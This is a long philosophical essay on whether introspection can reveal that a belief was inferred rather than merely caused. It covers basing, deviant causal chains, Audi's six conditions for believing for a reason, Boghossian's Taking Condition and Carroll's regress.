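# Whether Introspection Can Reveal if a Conclusion Was Inferred or Merely Caused

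## What it means to infer a conclusion rather than be caused to hold it

A woman believes that it is raining and that if it rains, the streets get wet. From these two beliefs she infers that the streets are wet. Inference, in this sense, is the psychological act or process of reaching a conclusion from premises, which here are the two beliefs she began with. Logicians also use the word for an argument, meaning a list of propositions with one marked as the conclusion. Unlike an argument, which can exist without anyone considering it, an inference in the psychological sense happens in someone's mind at a particular time. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2018) calls it "a movement of thought" in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. Even a bad inference is an inference. If she had concluded from the rain that the buses were on strike, she would have been reasoning, though poorly.

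In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) adapts an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline and so comes to believe that he sees her. The belief makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and the stain leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer the second from the first, because his reason for thinking his shirt is stained is the stain, not Aline's presence.

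A conclusion is *merely caused* when the reasoner's other states bring it about but the reasoner does not draw it from them as premises. The man's belief about his shirt is merely caused so far as Aline is concerned, though he may properly base it on what he sees when he looks down. The path through the hand, the cup and the cloth is a *deviant causal chain*, in which a premise belief causes a conclusion belief in the wrong way for inference.

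The coffee case lacks what epistemologists call *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which the believer holds it, as opposed to reasons that the believer merely has. Keith Allen Korcz explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* why epistemologists need this concept. Someone can have an excellent reason for a belief but hold it for a silly one, and then the excellent reason does nothing to justify that person in believing it. Boghossian treats inference as a special case of basing. The woman who infers that the streets are wet makes the rain her reason for thinking so. Basing is broader than inference because a belief can also be based on a perception, without any premises. It also lasts longer than an inference does. Most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but some philosophers hold that the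 belief is still based on whatever first produced it.

### Why causing is not enough, and why most writers still want a cause

In the coffee case, the chain of causes left the man's mind, passed through a cup and a shirt, and then returned. An easy repair might be to require only that a premise belief cause the conclusion directly. Kevin McCain has defended a theory of basing along these lines, which Korcz sets out. Roughly, one thing directly causes another if changing the first would change the second even with every other relevant event set aside. In the tea version, the pain directly causes the man's belief that his leg hurts, and the sight of Sylvia does not, so only the pain counts as his reason.

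McCain's theory has a drawback. Suppose the woman in the rain also believes that if the streets are wet, her shoes will get soaked, and she concludes that they will. The rain bears on this conclusion only through the wet streets. On McCain's theory, then, her belief about the shoes does not rest on her belief about the rain, which sounds wrong as a description of ordinary reasoning. McCain replies that the belief about the shoes can still *depend* on the belief about the rain without resting on it, and perhaps that makes the result tolerable.

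The more serious problem is that a direct causal link between two thoughts is not enough for inference. Boghossian describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought directly causes the second, but he does not treat his enjoyment as evidence of the world's misery. So the length of the causal chain was not the problem in the coffee case, or at least not the whole problem.

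Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, denies that an inference needs premises that really support its conclusion, and he is surely right. People often draw conclusions from premises that don't support them. We call this bad reasoning, which it could not be if reasoning required real support. So we can't explain why the depressive fails to infer by pointing out that fun is no evidence of suffering, whereas rain is good evidence of wet streets.

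Other repairs appeal to the reasoner's dispositions. John Turri's proposal, again in Korcz's summary, is that a reason is one's reason for a belief when its causing the belief manifests one of one's cognitive traits, such as a disposition to reason from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". The rain inference manifests a trait of that kind. The coffee chain as a whole does not, even if single links in it do. But it is hard to say what counts as manifesting a disposition. Blake-Turner (2022), in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, borrows an example from Ernest Sosa. A fragile vase falls and shatters, but only because a demon who hates to see fragile things hit hard floors blasts it at the moment of impact. The shattering does not manifest the vase's fragility. Distinguishing this case from an ordinary breakage seems to require the same distinction between right and wrong causal routes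 that the appeal to dispositions was supposed to provide. Blake-Turner thinks that defenders have replies, among them that manifestation is much more general than basing, so explaining basing by it would still be progress. The depressive raises a further difficulty, because he too has a settled disposition to form one judgement after another. A theory of this type must therefore say which dispositions are the reasoning kind.

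The main argument for keeping causation in the account is that people usually have more reasons than they use. Blake-Turner gives the example of taking an umbrella. It is raining, the umbrella would serve as a walking stick, and it goes well with his outfit. All three are reasons to take it, but he takes it for the sake of the outfit. The natural explanation of why the outfit is his reason, and the rain only a reason he had, is that the thought of the outfit moved him and the thought of the rain did not. The same holds for belief. If the woman knows that it is raining and has also heard from a neighbour that the streets are wet, she has two reasons for her conclusion, and a list of her beliefs will not show which one she used.

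Boghossian reports that everyone agrees that a person infers one thing from another only if accepting the premise causes them to accept the conclusion. There is less agreement that basing requires causation. Blake-Turner recounts Kieran Setiya's argument that believing something on the basis of evidence consists only in believing it and believing that the evidence supports it, with no causal link between the two. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, names Adam Leite as another exception to the causal view.

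The best-known counterexample to causal theories comes from Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. He then works through the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent, and he recognizes that it does. But the murders are so horrible, and he wants the culprit caught so badly, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him. Only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer holds that the reasoning can still give the lawyer knowledge, which would mean that a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because he saw no grounds for saying that the lawyer knows if his belief depends on the cards alone. Even someone who agrees with Lehrer can keep a causal condition on inference, because the lawyer did not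 reach his belief through the evidence. He already held it, and the evidence at most gave him a better justification for it.

A causal link is probably necessary for inference but certainly not sufficient, and philosophers dispute what else is required. Boghossian's answer, the Taking Condition, is that the reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

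### What a reasoner does and what a part of the reasoner does

Psychologists often speak of inferences made by a part of a person rather than by the person. For example, a person's two eyes receive slightly different images, and the early stages of the visual system use the difference to determine how far away things are. The person simply sees a cup within reach, without working out the distance from the two images. Scientists have described such processing as unconscious inference since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century.

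In 1969, Daniel Dennett distinguished "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" (quoted in Hornsby 2000, *Personal and sub personal*) from the level of brains and nervous systems. Philosophers call these the *person level* and the *sub-personal level*. The beliefs in both the coffee case and the rain case belong to a whole person, but only in the rain case did the person do something with them.

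A person-level inference need not be slow or deliberate. Boghossian points out that the rain inference takes almost no effort or attention, yet still seems to be something one does. Nor should "person-level" mean "conscious" by definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of English speakers who say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house". Few of them know that they follow an order, yet it is natural to credit the ability to the speaker and not to some component of the speaker's brain. Including awareness in the definition would also settle by stipulation whether a person can infer without being aware of it, which is one of the questions that most need argument.

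Whether a belief was inferred or merely caused matters because, as Siegel observes in *Inference without Reckoning*, someone who infers from poorly justified beliefs ends up with a poorly justified conclusion. If the woman learns that the noise on her roof was a garden hose and not rain, her belief about the streets loses its support. But the man's belief about his shirt is no less justified if he learns that the visitor was Aline's sister rather than Aline. People are also responsible for what they infer. Boghossian remarks that nobody blames a person for digesting badly, whereas a careless inference counts against the person who made it. He makes the same distinction for vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. No one is at fault for seeing them that way, but someone who knows about the illusion and still believes that the lines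 differ is at fault. He does not count machines as inferring, because we do not hold them responsible for their reasoning. Whether language models (the programs behind chatbots) belong with them is a separate question.

### Two questions, and what introspection could settle

The *constitutive question* about the woman in the rain is what makes her move from premises to conclusion an inference. The *access question* is whether she can tell by introspection that it was one.

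Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that is not open to observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept: the process must aim at knowledge of mental states rather than the outside world, concern only one's own mind, and concern what is happening now or has only just happened. A man who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have learned it that way. A woman who asks herself why she changed her mind last month is not introspecting either, because she is remembering, or perhaps constructing a plausible explanation.

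Philosophers generally agree that we cannot introspect early vision. Beliefs and conscious experiences are the usual examples of what we can introspect, and whether people have any special access to the bases of their own decisions is disputed. That dispute matters for inference. Suppose the depressive can tell by introspection that he has the thought about fun, and that he then has the thought about suffering. To know that he did not infer one from the other, he must also know something about how they are connected. In the coffee case, a bystander could have seen the connection by watching the coffee travel from the cup to the shirt. The depressive's two thoughts have no such visible link, so if he cannot learn about the connection by introspection, it is not obvious how he could.

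An answer to either question leaves the other open. The table sets out four combinations, each of them coherent.

| | **The reasoner can tell by introspection** | **The reasoner cannot tell by introspection** |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference requires awareness that the premises support the conclusion** | She is aware of the support, and on looking inward she can also find that this awareness led her to the conclusion. | She is aware of the support, but looking inward does not reveal whether this awareness led her to the conclusion or only came along with it. |
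| **Inference requires no such awareness** | She would have inferred even if she had noticed nothing, but people happen to have a reliable inner sign of having inferred. | She inferred, and if she ever learns of it, she learns as an observer would. |

The upper right-hand cell is the easiest to overlook. Imagine a man who dreads slipping, and whose dread alone convinces him that the streets are wet. He also knows that it is raining and sees that rain would make them wet, but this awareness of support did not produce his belief. If he cannot tell his own case from the woman's by introspection, then awareness of support may be necessary for inference and still be a poor guide to whether one has occurred. The lower left-hand cell has an ordinary parallel in sneezing. A sneeze does not require anyone's awareness to be a sneeze, yet people can nearly always tell when they have sneezed. For the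 lower right-hand cell, Korcz gives a similar case in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*. Patrons of a bar receive subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels, and come to believe that it does. If they respond to such messages reliably, he suggests, we might say that they know it and that their belief rests on a reason, although they have no idea what the reason is.

Some proposals would merge the two questions. Boghossian considers one, which he credits to a conversation with Tim Scanlon, that premises that caused a conclusion count as the person's reasons for it because the person would cite them if asked. An honest answer to "why do you think so?" would then help make it true that those were the person's reasons. Boghossian objects that what people are disposed to say about their reasons may be very good evidence of what those reasons were, but it cannot make it true that a premise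 played its causal role at the time.

A definition of inference can also require introspective access. Boghossian describes person-level reasoning as action in which the reasoner is aware, or can become aware, of why he is moving from some beliefs to others. Siegel notes that one could in principle drop this awareness requirement and still require the reasoner to represent the premises as supporting the conclusion. If one keeps the requirement, then by definition anyone who infers can become aware of why. But the man who dreads slipping can still sincerely but wrongly believe that he inferred from the rain that the streets were wet.

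## Robert Audi: inference as a conscious step from premises

Some readers of the philosopher Robert Audi take him to hold that a person infers only by stepping consciously from premises she has marked as premises. His view of ethics makes this reading tempting. He holds that we can see that one person is wronging another, much as we can see that someone is furious, and that we often do so without inferring anything. An opponent will suspect that we do make a quick inference in these cases, and that Audi misses it because he only counts slow, explicit inferences. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen put a version of this objection to him, suggesting that perhaps Audi recognises an inference only where someone consciously draws a belief from premises and explicitly registers them as her evidence.

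Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, rejects the suggestion that inference requires a conscious, articulated step: "That notion is too narrow, and I do not rely on it." The reasoner need not put her premises into words or consciously consider them as premises. Audi describes inferring as moving along a path from what one mental state represents to what another represents, and he grants that we can do this "without noticing it". The woman who concludes from the rain that the streets are wet need not think the word "therefore", and she may hardly register that she has concluded anything. What Audi does require depends on whether we are asking about a mental event or about what a belief rests on.

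### Inferring a belief and holding it for a reason

Suppose a man walks past a bakery and sees that it has closed down. A month later he hears that the baker has retired. He eventually forgets what he saw, and if asked why he thinks the bakery has closed, he mentions the retirement. He never reasoned from the retirement to the closure, since he already believed the bakery had closed when he heard the news. Yet it is natural to say that his belief in the closure now rests on his belief in the retirement.

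Audi allows for such cases. He calls a belief inferential if it rests on another belief, even if the person never consciously or unconsciously went through an episode of inferring one from the other. As he puts it, a belief held for a reason need not be a reasoned belief, one arrived at by reasoning. This usage causes much of the confusion about his view. When he denies that a perceptual belief is inferential, he means that it doesn't get its justification from other beliefs, not that no episode of inference took place.

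His most detailed account of holding a belief for a reason is in a 1986 paper, "Belief, Reason, and Inference", which Korcz quotes at length in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*. Let *p* be what the person believes and *r* her reason. She believes *p* for the reason *r*, according to Audi, when six conditions hold:

1. She believes *p*, and she believes *r*.
2. She believes that *r* supports *p*, or something to that effect. Audi calls this a *connecting belief*.
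3. Her belief in *r* and her connecting belief together explain why she believes *p*.
4. She is disposed to attribute her belief in *p* to those two beliefs, without having to infer that they are its source and without first hunting for reasons.
5. The two beliefs do not produce or sustain her belief in *p* by accident.
6. They do not produce or sustain it through an "alien intermediary".

The woman in the rain meets the conditions because she believes that it is raining, takes this to mean that the streets are wet, believes that they are wet for this reason, and would say so at once. The man who spilled his coffee on seeing Aline fails the second condition, because he does not think that Aline's presence supports his belief that his shirt is stained. He also fails the sixth if a cup and a shirt count as alien. The depressive's two thoughts are more directly linked causally, but he too lacks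 the belief that one supports the other.

The list does not require the connecting belief to be conscious or sophisticated. Support can be any of several relations, such as implying, confirming or explaining, and Audi allows a version of the belief for people who have no concept of evidence. For example, a child can believe of the rain that if it is falling, the streets are wet, without needing any belief about reasons.

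Audi adds the second and fourth conditions to separate a belief that a reason guides from one that it merely causes. He describes beliefs held for reasons as "responses to reasons, and not mere effects". One sign of guidance is that a reason does not bring about just any belief. If a driver believes that his brakes are squeaking, he will probably come to believe that they are worn. He will not come to believe that he is being a nuisance unless he also thinks that squeaky brakes are enough to make someone a nuisance. Audi attributes the difference to the connecting belief, which the driver has in the first case and lacks in the second.

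The third condition keeps causation in the account, and Audi defends it against Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer, who believes his client is innocent because of the cards and also has a sound argument for it. Audi notes that the lawyer would have believed his client guilty if the cards had indicated guilt. He would also have believed the client innocent even if the client had been guilty, and would have accepted other falsehoods about the crime if the cards had supported them. Audi concludes that the lawyer believes the truth only by luck and that the argument does not justify his belief. Korcz replies that we can change the example so that the cards are reliable and the lawyer knows it. This removes the luck, but it does not show that the lawyer's belief rests on the argument as well as on the cards, which was the point in dispute.

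Two further cases from Korcz bear more closely on what a reasoner can tell about herself. In one, Wiley has read so much about roadrunners, and watched so many films of them, that his head is full of images of them. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. He knows that any small blur on that road is probably a roadrunner, and for that reason he believes he has seen one. But he mistakenly thinks he saw the bird clearly, and if asked why he believes it was a roadrunner, he would appeal to that clear view. So he fails the fourth condition, though his belief seems to rest on what he knows about roadrunners.

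Audi replies that if a person cannot connect his belief with a reason, that reason is not guiding him, and he believes because of it but not for it. This sounds a little stubborn applied to Wiley, whose knowledge of roadrunners influenced his belief exactly as knowledge should. Audi could give a better reply, since he holds that meeting the six conditions is enough for a belief to rest on a reason, but not that it is the only way. He can admit that Wiley's belief rests on his knowledge of roadrunners and deny only that this knowledge is a reason *for which* Wiley believes, in the full sense. But then the six conditions are no longer a general account of basing.

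In Korcz's other case, a man carried away by a television commercial comes to believe that Pepsi is good because the advertisements are so clever. Asked why he thinks so, he talks excitedly about the advertisements. Yet if he considered whether clever advertisements are a sign of good soda, he would find the idea ridiculous. Korcz concludes that people can spontaneously cite a reason without any connecting belief. That seems right, but it supports Audi's view at least as much as it undermines it. One of the man's beliefs seems merely to have caused the other, and the missing connecting belief explains why. The case does give us reason to doubt that a person who readily cites a reason must have drawn a conclusion from it.

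### Why perception should not count as hidden argument

In a well-known example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, someone comes upon hoodlums setting fire to a cat and sees at once that this is wrong. According to Väyrynen, this response must depend on background beliefs that relate burning animals to wrongness. If so, those beliefs might seem to be premises, and the judgement about the cat their conclusion.

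Audi grants that a person may need certain beliefs in order to have moral concepts, and that beliefs can causally affect what someone experiences. But, as in the coffee case, a belief can help cause a judgement without being a premise for it. He makes the same point about recognising a friend, Rosaria, in an airport. Her colours and shape cause him to recognise her, and his mind has to process a lot of information about them, but he does not infer her identity from the shape of her face.

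This matters a good deal to Audi because a belief that rests on premises can be no better justified than they are. If every perceptual belief rested on further beliefs, those would need justification too, and it is hard to see where this would stop. As a *foundationalist*, Audi thinks it stops with basic beliefs, whose justification does not come from other beliefs. His version is moderate. He claims that some beliefs are basic on each occasion, but not that they are always the same ones or that any belief is beyond doubt.

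Audi gives the example of someone lighting a cigarette beside a haystack on which a child is playing. An onlooker senses immediately that she must intervene. She believes the premises of an argument for intervening: cigarettes drop ash, hay burns, and the child is on the hay. But it does not follow that she used them, because in Audi's view a belief "need not arise from inference just because the believer has premises for it". He says the mind has shortcuts and can sometimes go directly to a belief it would ordinarily reach by many steps, so one observer may simply see what another has to infer.

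The best argument for Audi's view does not depend on any doctrine in ethics. If we count every useful handling of information as inference, we have to include early vision, and the contrast between inferring a conclusion and being caused to hold it loses its point. Audi does not object to scientists using the word this way. He quotes Green, for whom locating an object in the space around the perceiver can be an inference. He says only that inferences of this type need not be drawn by anyone, need not be valid or invalid, and need not "figure in consciousness as reasoning does". Inference in the ordinary sense is between things that the person herself represents, so it is at least the kind of thing she could notice, even if she sometimes doesn't.

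### Conclusions of reflection

Moral intuitions often take longer to form than seeing a wrong done, and people may think for some time before a moral claim strikes them as true. In *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics*, Audi (2008) argues that intuitions can still have justification that does not come from inference. He applies this to both judgements about single cases and basic moral principles, which intuitionists typically regard as self-evident. He develops the comparison between intuition and perception further in *Intuition and Its Place in Ethics* (2015).

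To make room for slow intuitions, Audi distinguishes conclusions of inference, which we draw from premises, from conclusions of reflection, which we reach by considering a matter as a whole, without relying on any particular premise. An example from his paper on moral perception can illustrate this, though he uses it for another purpose. Before a meeting, a domineering man shakes the hand of a smaller man of lower status. We notice that he squeezes hard and that the other man's hand is red, but it strikes us only later that we witnessed an intimidation. Audi explains the delay by saying that we did not at first see the squeeze *as* domineering. On this account, thinking it over changed how the whole scene looked, and we did not need to add up the evidence.

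Audi draws a second distinction for self-evident claims, between internal and external inference. Take the claim that if *p* entails *q*, *q* entails *r*, *r* entails *s*, and *s* is false, then *p* is false. Most of us have to work out that *p* entails *r*, and then that *p* entails *s*, before we see that the claim is true. These inferences are internal because they only spell out what the claim itself says. An external inference would bring in a premise from elsewhere, for example that a logic textbook lists the claim as true. Audi thinks that internal inferences help us understand the claim, and that once we understand it, our understanding justifies us in believing it. The claim is then not a conclusion from premises, even though we made inferences in coming to understand it.

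That seems plausible for a chain of three entailments, but with a chain of thirty it is harder to believe that the intermediate results are only aids to understanding. Most people would rely on each result to get to the next, and would lose confidence in the whole chain if they found a mistake at step twelve.

In *Reflections on Reflection in Robert Audi's Moral Intuitionism*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether reflection, as Audi describes it, involves inference. He also asks whether a person's conclusions of reflection could be justified if she had no beliefs about how reliable her reflection is, or had no ability to infer. If she needs such beliefs or such an ability, he suggests, then their justification depends on inference. And if conclusions of reflection depend on inference, they can't do what a foundationalist wants them to do, which is to stop the sceptic's demand for one reason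 after another.

Audi's remarks on perception answer the last two of these worries. He says that what matters in moral perception is whether the process leading to a judgement is good evidence for it, for instance by being reliable. The perceiver need not have a theory of the process. A child who sees a stabbing can have grounds for thinking it wrong without yet believing that stabbings in general are wrong. By the same reasoning, a person who reflects well needs reliable reflection, but she need not believe that it is reliable. The other worry concerns the ability to infer. Audi points out, when discussing moral concepts, that what a person needs to acquire an ability need not be present each time she uses it. So even if only creatures that can infer are able to reflect, it would not follow that they infer whenever they reflect.

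The charge that reflection itself involves inference is harder to answer. Suppose two people think back to the handshake. One adds up the hard squeeze, the red hand and the man's reputation, and concludes that it was an intimidation. The other finds that the scene now looks like one. Asked why they think so, both will mention the squeeze, the hand and the reputation, and agree that these support their judgement. The second person has the premises and the connecting belief, and he is disposed to cite them. Under the six conditions from 1986, his judgement is therefore a belief held for reasons, and so inferential in Audi's own sense, unless Audi can show that the premises and connecting belief do not explain it. Audi can insist that the look of the whole scene explains the judgement, rather than the separate beliefs. But he would need an independent way of telling when that is so, and the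 distinction between two kinds of conclusion does not provide one.

The choice between the two may be a false one. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, argues that some apparently justified beliefs fit neither the inferential nor the non-inferential category, and that there is pressure to put them in each. The second observer's judgement about the handshake looks like a good candidate.

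### What the reasoner can tell

Audi claims less about introspective access than his reputation suggests. Under his fourth condition, anyone who believes something for a reason is disposed to attribute her belief to that reason, and she does not have to work this out from her own behaviour as an observer would. But knowing what her belief is based on does not settle whether she inferred it. The man who believes that the bakery has closed can correctly say that he believes it because the baker retired, but he would be wrong to add that he inferred it.

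She also cannot rule out an inference just because she noticed none. Audi's contrast with Green suggests that ordinary reasoning appears in consciousness in some way, yet he also says that we can infer without noticing. The two remarks are consistent if a thought can pass through consciousness without attracting attention. Audi allows that a listener may similarly hear an inverted melody in a piece by Mozart without noticing it. If inferences can also pass through consciousness unnoticed, a person who looks inward has a fair chance of catching one, especially if she is paying attention at the time, but she may still miss it.

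Anders Nes, in *The Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, compares two quick judgements that test Audi's account. In the first, he comes home, sees his partner's car in the driveway, and infers that she is in. He need not say "so" or "therefore" to himself. But if someone asked why he thought she was in, he would mention the car straight away, and he would already know that it was evidence. This ordinary inference fits Audi's conditions well, since he knows what he relied on.

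The second judgement comes from research by the psychologist Klein and colleagues. A firefighter led his men to the back of a burning house, where the fire seemed to be, and turned a hose on it. When the water did not have the effect he expected, he backed off and tried again, and noticed that it was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He put his decision down to a sixth sense. Systematic questioning and research only later identified the failure of the water, the heat and the quiet as the cues to which he had probably responded.

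The firefighter had noticed each of these things, but he was not disposed to cite them, so he fails Audi's fourth condition. It is also doubtful that he had a connecting belief. In Audi's full sense, then, he did not believe there was danger *for* those reasons. Audi's later remarks leave open whether he inferred it anyway. He may have inferred the danger from the cues without noticing, or experience may have given him a shortcut, so that he perceived directly what a novice would have had to infer. Discovering the cues afterwards does not settle which happened, because by Audi's own principle the availability of good premises does not show that anyone used them. The firefighter's testimony does not settle it either. This is a real gap in the theory, because Audi distinguishes an unnoticed inference from a shortcut but gives us little help in finding out which occurred.

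Nes adds a variation that shows a further weakness in the firefighter's evidence about himself. Suppose a hypnotist had earlier taught the firefighter what the cues were and why they indicate danger, and had arranged for him to recall this only when someone questioned him about such a judgement. He would now cite the heat and the quiet as readily as Nes cites the car, but his original judgement would still have been a hunch. Audi's account can yield this result, because the hypnotist's lesson played no part in producing the judgement, so the third condition fails. But that condition concerns what explains the belief, and the firefighter could not discover that it fails from how readily the reasons come to him.

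### Whether Audi plays down the process of inferring

Boghossian cites the 1986 paper as the work of a philosopher who "downplays the importance of the psychological process" of inference. He has in mind people who think the process matters only to the history of a belief, and that a theory of justification can ignore it. He thinks they are wrong, because we are responsible for how we manage our beliefs.

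The six conditions give him considerable support. They describe what a person believes at a given time, what explains that belief, and what she is disposed to say. She can meet all of them without ever having drawn an inference. Audi does discuss the process of inference at the start of the chapter on inference in his textbook *Epistemology* (1998). But in his account of believing for a reason, that process is just one of the ways a belief can come to be based on a reason.

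Audi's connecting belief requires the believer to see some support for what she believes, so his account is not only about causes and effects. Nes groups him with Boghossian on this point, but the two disagree about when the reason for a belief is fixed. Boghossian holds that a belief keeps the basis on which the person first formed it unless she explicitly reconsiders the matter. This implies that the man's belief about the bakery still rests on what he saw through the window, though he has forgotten it. For Audi, the reason that counts is the one that sustains the belief now. If that is the baker's retirement, the man believes for a reason from which he never inferred anything, so he could never have noticed himself making that inference.

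## The view that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion

Audi asks what sustains a belief now, whereas Boghossian wants an appreciation of support to operate at the moment of inferring. He credits the idea to Gottlob Frege, the German founder of modern logic. *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* (Wright 2013) examines Boghossian's adaptation of Frege's formula, according to which a person infers *q* from *p* when she judges that *q* because she takes *p*, presumed true, to support it.

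The formula must be changed to cover reasoning from a supposition. A detective may suppose that the butler is guilty, work out that he must then have been in two places at once, and drop the supposition. She has inferred this conclusion without ever judging it true. Wright therefore replaces judging with accepting, since a person can accept a claim merely within a supposition, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

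Boghossian's Taking Condition says that in inference, the reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion *because* she takes them to. Someone could accept the first part and reject the second. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, give the example of a person who reasons that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, that they are not in her jacket, and so they are in her bag. Perhaps she counts as taking the premises to support the conclusion simply because she reasoned from them to it. Her taking would then be a by-product of the inference and could not explain it.

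McHugh and Way also distinguish taking the premises to support the conclusion from merely treating them as supporting it. A person can treat a vase as valuable, handling it in a way that would make sense only if it were valuable, without thinking of it as valuable. McHugh and Way accept that reasoners treat their premises as supporting their conclusions, but deny that reasoners must represent them as doing so.

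The "because" in the Taking Condition raises a further problem. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, imagines that the depressive comes to think that his having fun supports the conclusion that the world is full of suffering. By association, this thought causes him to believe that he is the King of Spain, which is plainly not an inference. But the same associative process could instead have caused him to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then have taken his premise to support his conclusion, and believed the conclusion because of that, without inferring it. Boghossian concedes that the taking must cause the conclusion in the right way, but he does not say what the right way is. The Taking Condition therefore excludes the original depressive, who sees no support, but does not solve the problem of deviant causal chains. McHugh and Way add that a solution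 to that problem would also exclude the original depressive, making the taking redundant. They may be right, but there is no agreed solution yet.

### Boghossian's grades of inference

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which he calls System 1, from slow, effortful thinking, which he calls System 2. Boghossian places the rain inference between them and labels it 1.5. His 2018 paper extends the label into a scale with 2.0 as the top grade. In 2.0 reasoning, a person considers something she believes, asks herself what else it gives her reason to believe, has the impression that a certain claim follows, and judges that claim true. People reason like this when they work out a proof, and Boghossian thinks they do it in everyday life more often than philosophers now admit. The lower grades lack some of these features.

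| | **2.0** | **1.75** | **1.5** | **1.25** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly judges the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explicitly asks what else they support | Yes | Yes | No | No, and may be unable to |
| Explicitly takes them to support the conclusion | Yes | Yes | No | No, and may be unable to |
| Knows the principle that makes the step a good one | Yes | No | No | No |
| Believes the conclusion because she believes the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
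| Believes the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |

In the rain case, the premise and the conclusion are both conscious, but the reasoner doesn't seem to have any thought about whether the premise supports the conclusion. Grade 1.25 covers children's reasoning. For example, Jack is playing hide and seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. She wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so he looks elsewhere. Jack may be too young even to form the thought that one thing supports another.

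So Boghossian's main example of inference appears to fail his own condition. He replies that the taking is *tacit*, meaning that it guides the reasoner without being conscious at the time. He compares it to the rules for unlocking a phone. The owner first learns them explicitly and later follows them while thinking of other things. If the phone doesn't respond, she tries to recall the rules, which suggests that she had them all along.

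He insists on a taking, even a hidden one, because without it he sees only a person who thinks the premise and then finds the conclusion in her mind. Nothing in this would make the premise her reason, or make her answerable for having reasoned badly. He also points out that "so" fits naturally before the conclusion of even the quickest inference, and asks what the word could express if not that the premises support the conclusion. McHugh and Way answer that "so" may only mark that the speaker is making an inference.

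### Carroll's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a dialogue about a reasoner who accepts the premises of a good argument and still does not accept its conclusion. Chudnoff, in *Inferential Seemings*, uses it to introduce the main difficulty for views like Boghossian's. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

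(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not a further claim, C: that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Suppose Achilles persuades him to add C to his premises. The Tortoise can now ask whether A, B and C together support Z. To be satisfied that they do, he needs to accept D: that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He can then ask the same question about all four premises, and so on. However many such claims he accepts, he gets no nearer to Z.

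Suppose the woman's taking is a belief that the rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet. She then has to get from her premises and this belief to her conclusion. If she does so by inference, the Taking Condition applies to that inference too, so she needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion. Using that belief would require another inference, and so on, so she would have to finish infinitely many inferences before she could make one. Boghossian calls this the *egress regress*, because the difficulty is in getting out of the taking and into the conclusion.

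Another regress, the *ingress regress*, concerns how the reasoner came to take the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way ask how a detective could reasonably believe that the fingerprints on a weapon support the butler's guilt. He would apparently have to infer this from something more general about fingerprints and weapons. But then he would also have to take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion.

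Wright combines the two regresses into a dilemma. If the woman's taking is general, so that she takes all steps of a certain form to be good, she must recognise that the present step has that form and apply the general claim to it, which looks like an inference. If her taking is about this step alone, we have to explain how she can produce such takings for any number of steps she has never met. The natural explanation is that she derives them from something general, and that is an inference too. Attributing the takings to some part of her brain doesn't help, since a finite part of a brain can't complete an infinite series of steps either.

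Boghossian once thought these problems could not be solved but now thinks he can solve them. He replies to the ingress regress by holding that basic takings come from intuition. The woman has a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion is too, and she does not need to infer anything to have this impression. He replies to the egress regress with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls what the player does, and Boghossian says the player need not infer anything to act on it.

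Smithies doubts this. The tennis player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left. This belief combines with his conditional intention to produce an intention to hit a backhand now, which looks like an inference, though it happens too quickly for him to think it through. The example is especially awkward for Boghossian because it closely resembles his own example of practical inference, in which someone who intends to go to Paris, and believes that if he goes he will buy a ticket, comes to intend to buy a ticket. Boghossian could say that the tennis player isn't inferring because he doesn't take his premises to support his conclusion, but that would assume the condition Boghossian is trying to defend.

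### Children and animals

To believe that one thing supports another, a person seems to need the concept of support. McHugh and Way note that a small child may lack this concept, whether we understand support as entailment, as probability or as giving a reason. If we make the taking simpler, so that Jack need only think "if her bicycle is there, she isn't", it looks exactly like another premise, and Carroll's regress becomes harder to avoid.

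Boghossian conjectures that children acquire a rough notion of "follows from" at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish how things look from how they are. He notes that they also start using "so" early, and that adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. This may cover Jack, but it is less likely to cover Smithies's toddler, who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", or a dog that fetches a ball to play with whoever it expects to come in. Boghossian says animals do not infer in his sense because they lack the control over their thinking that would make them responsible for it.

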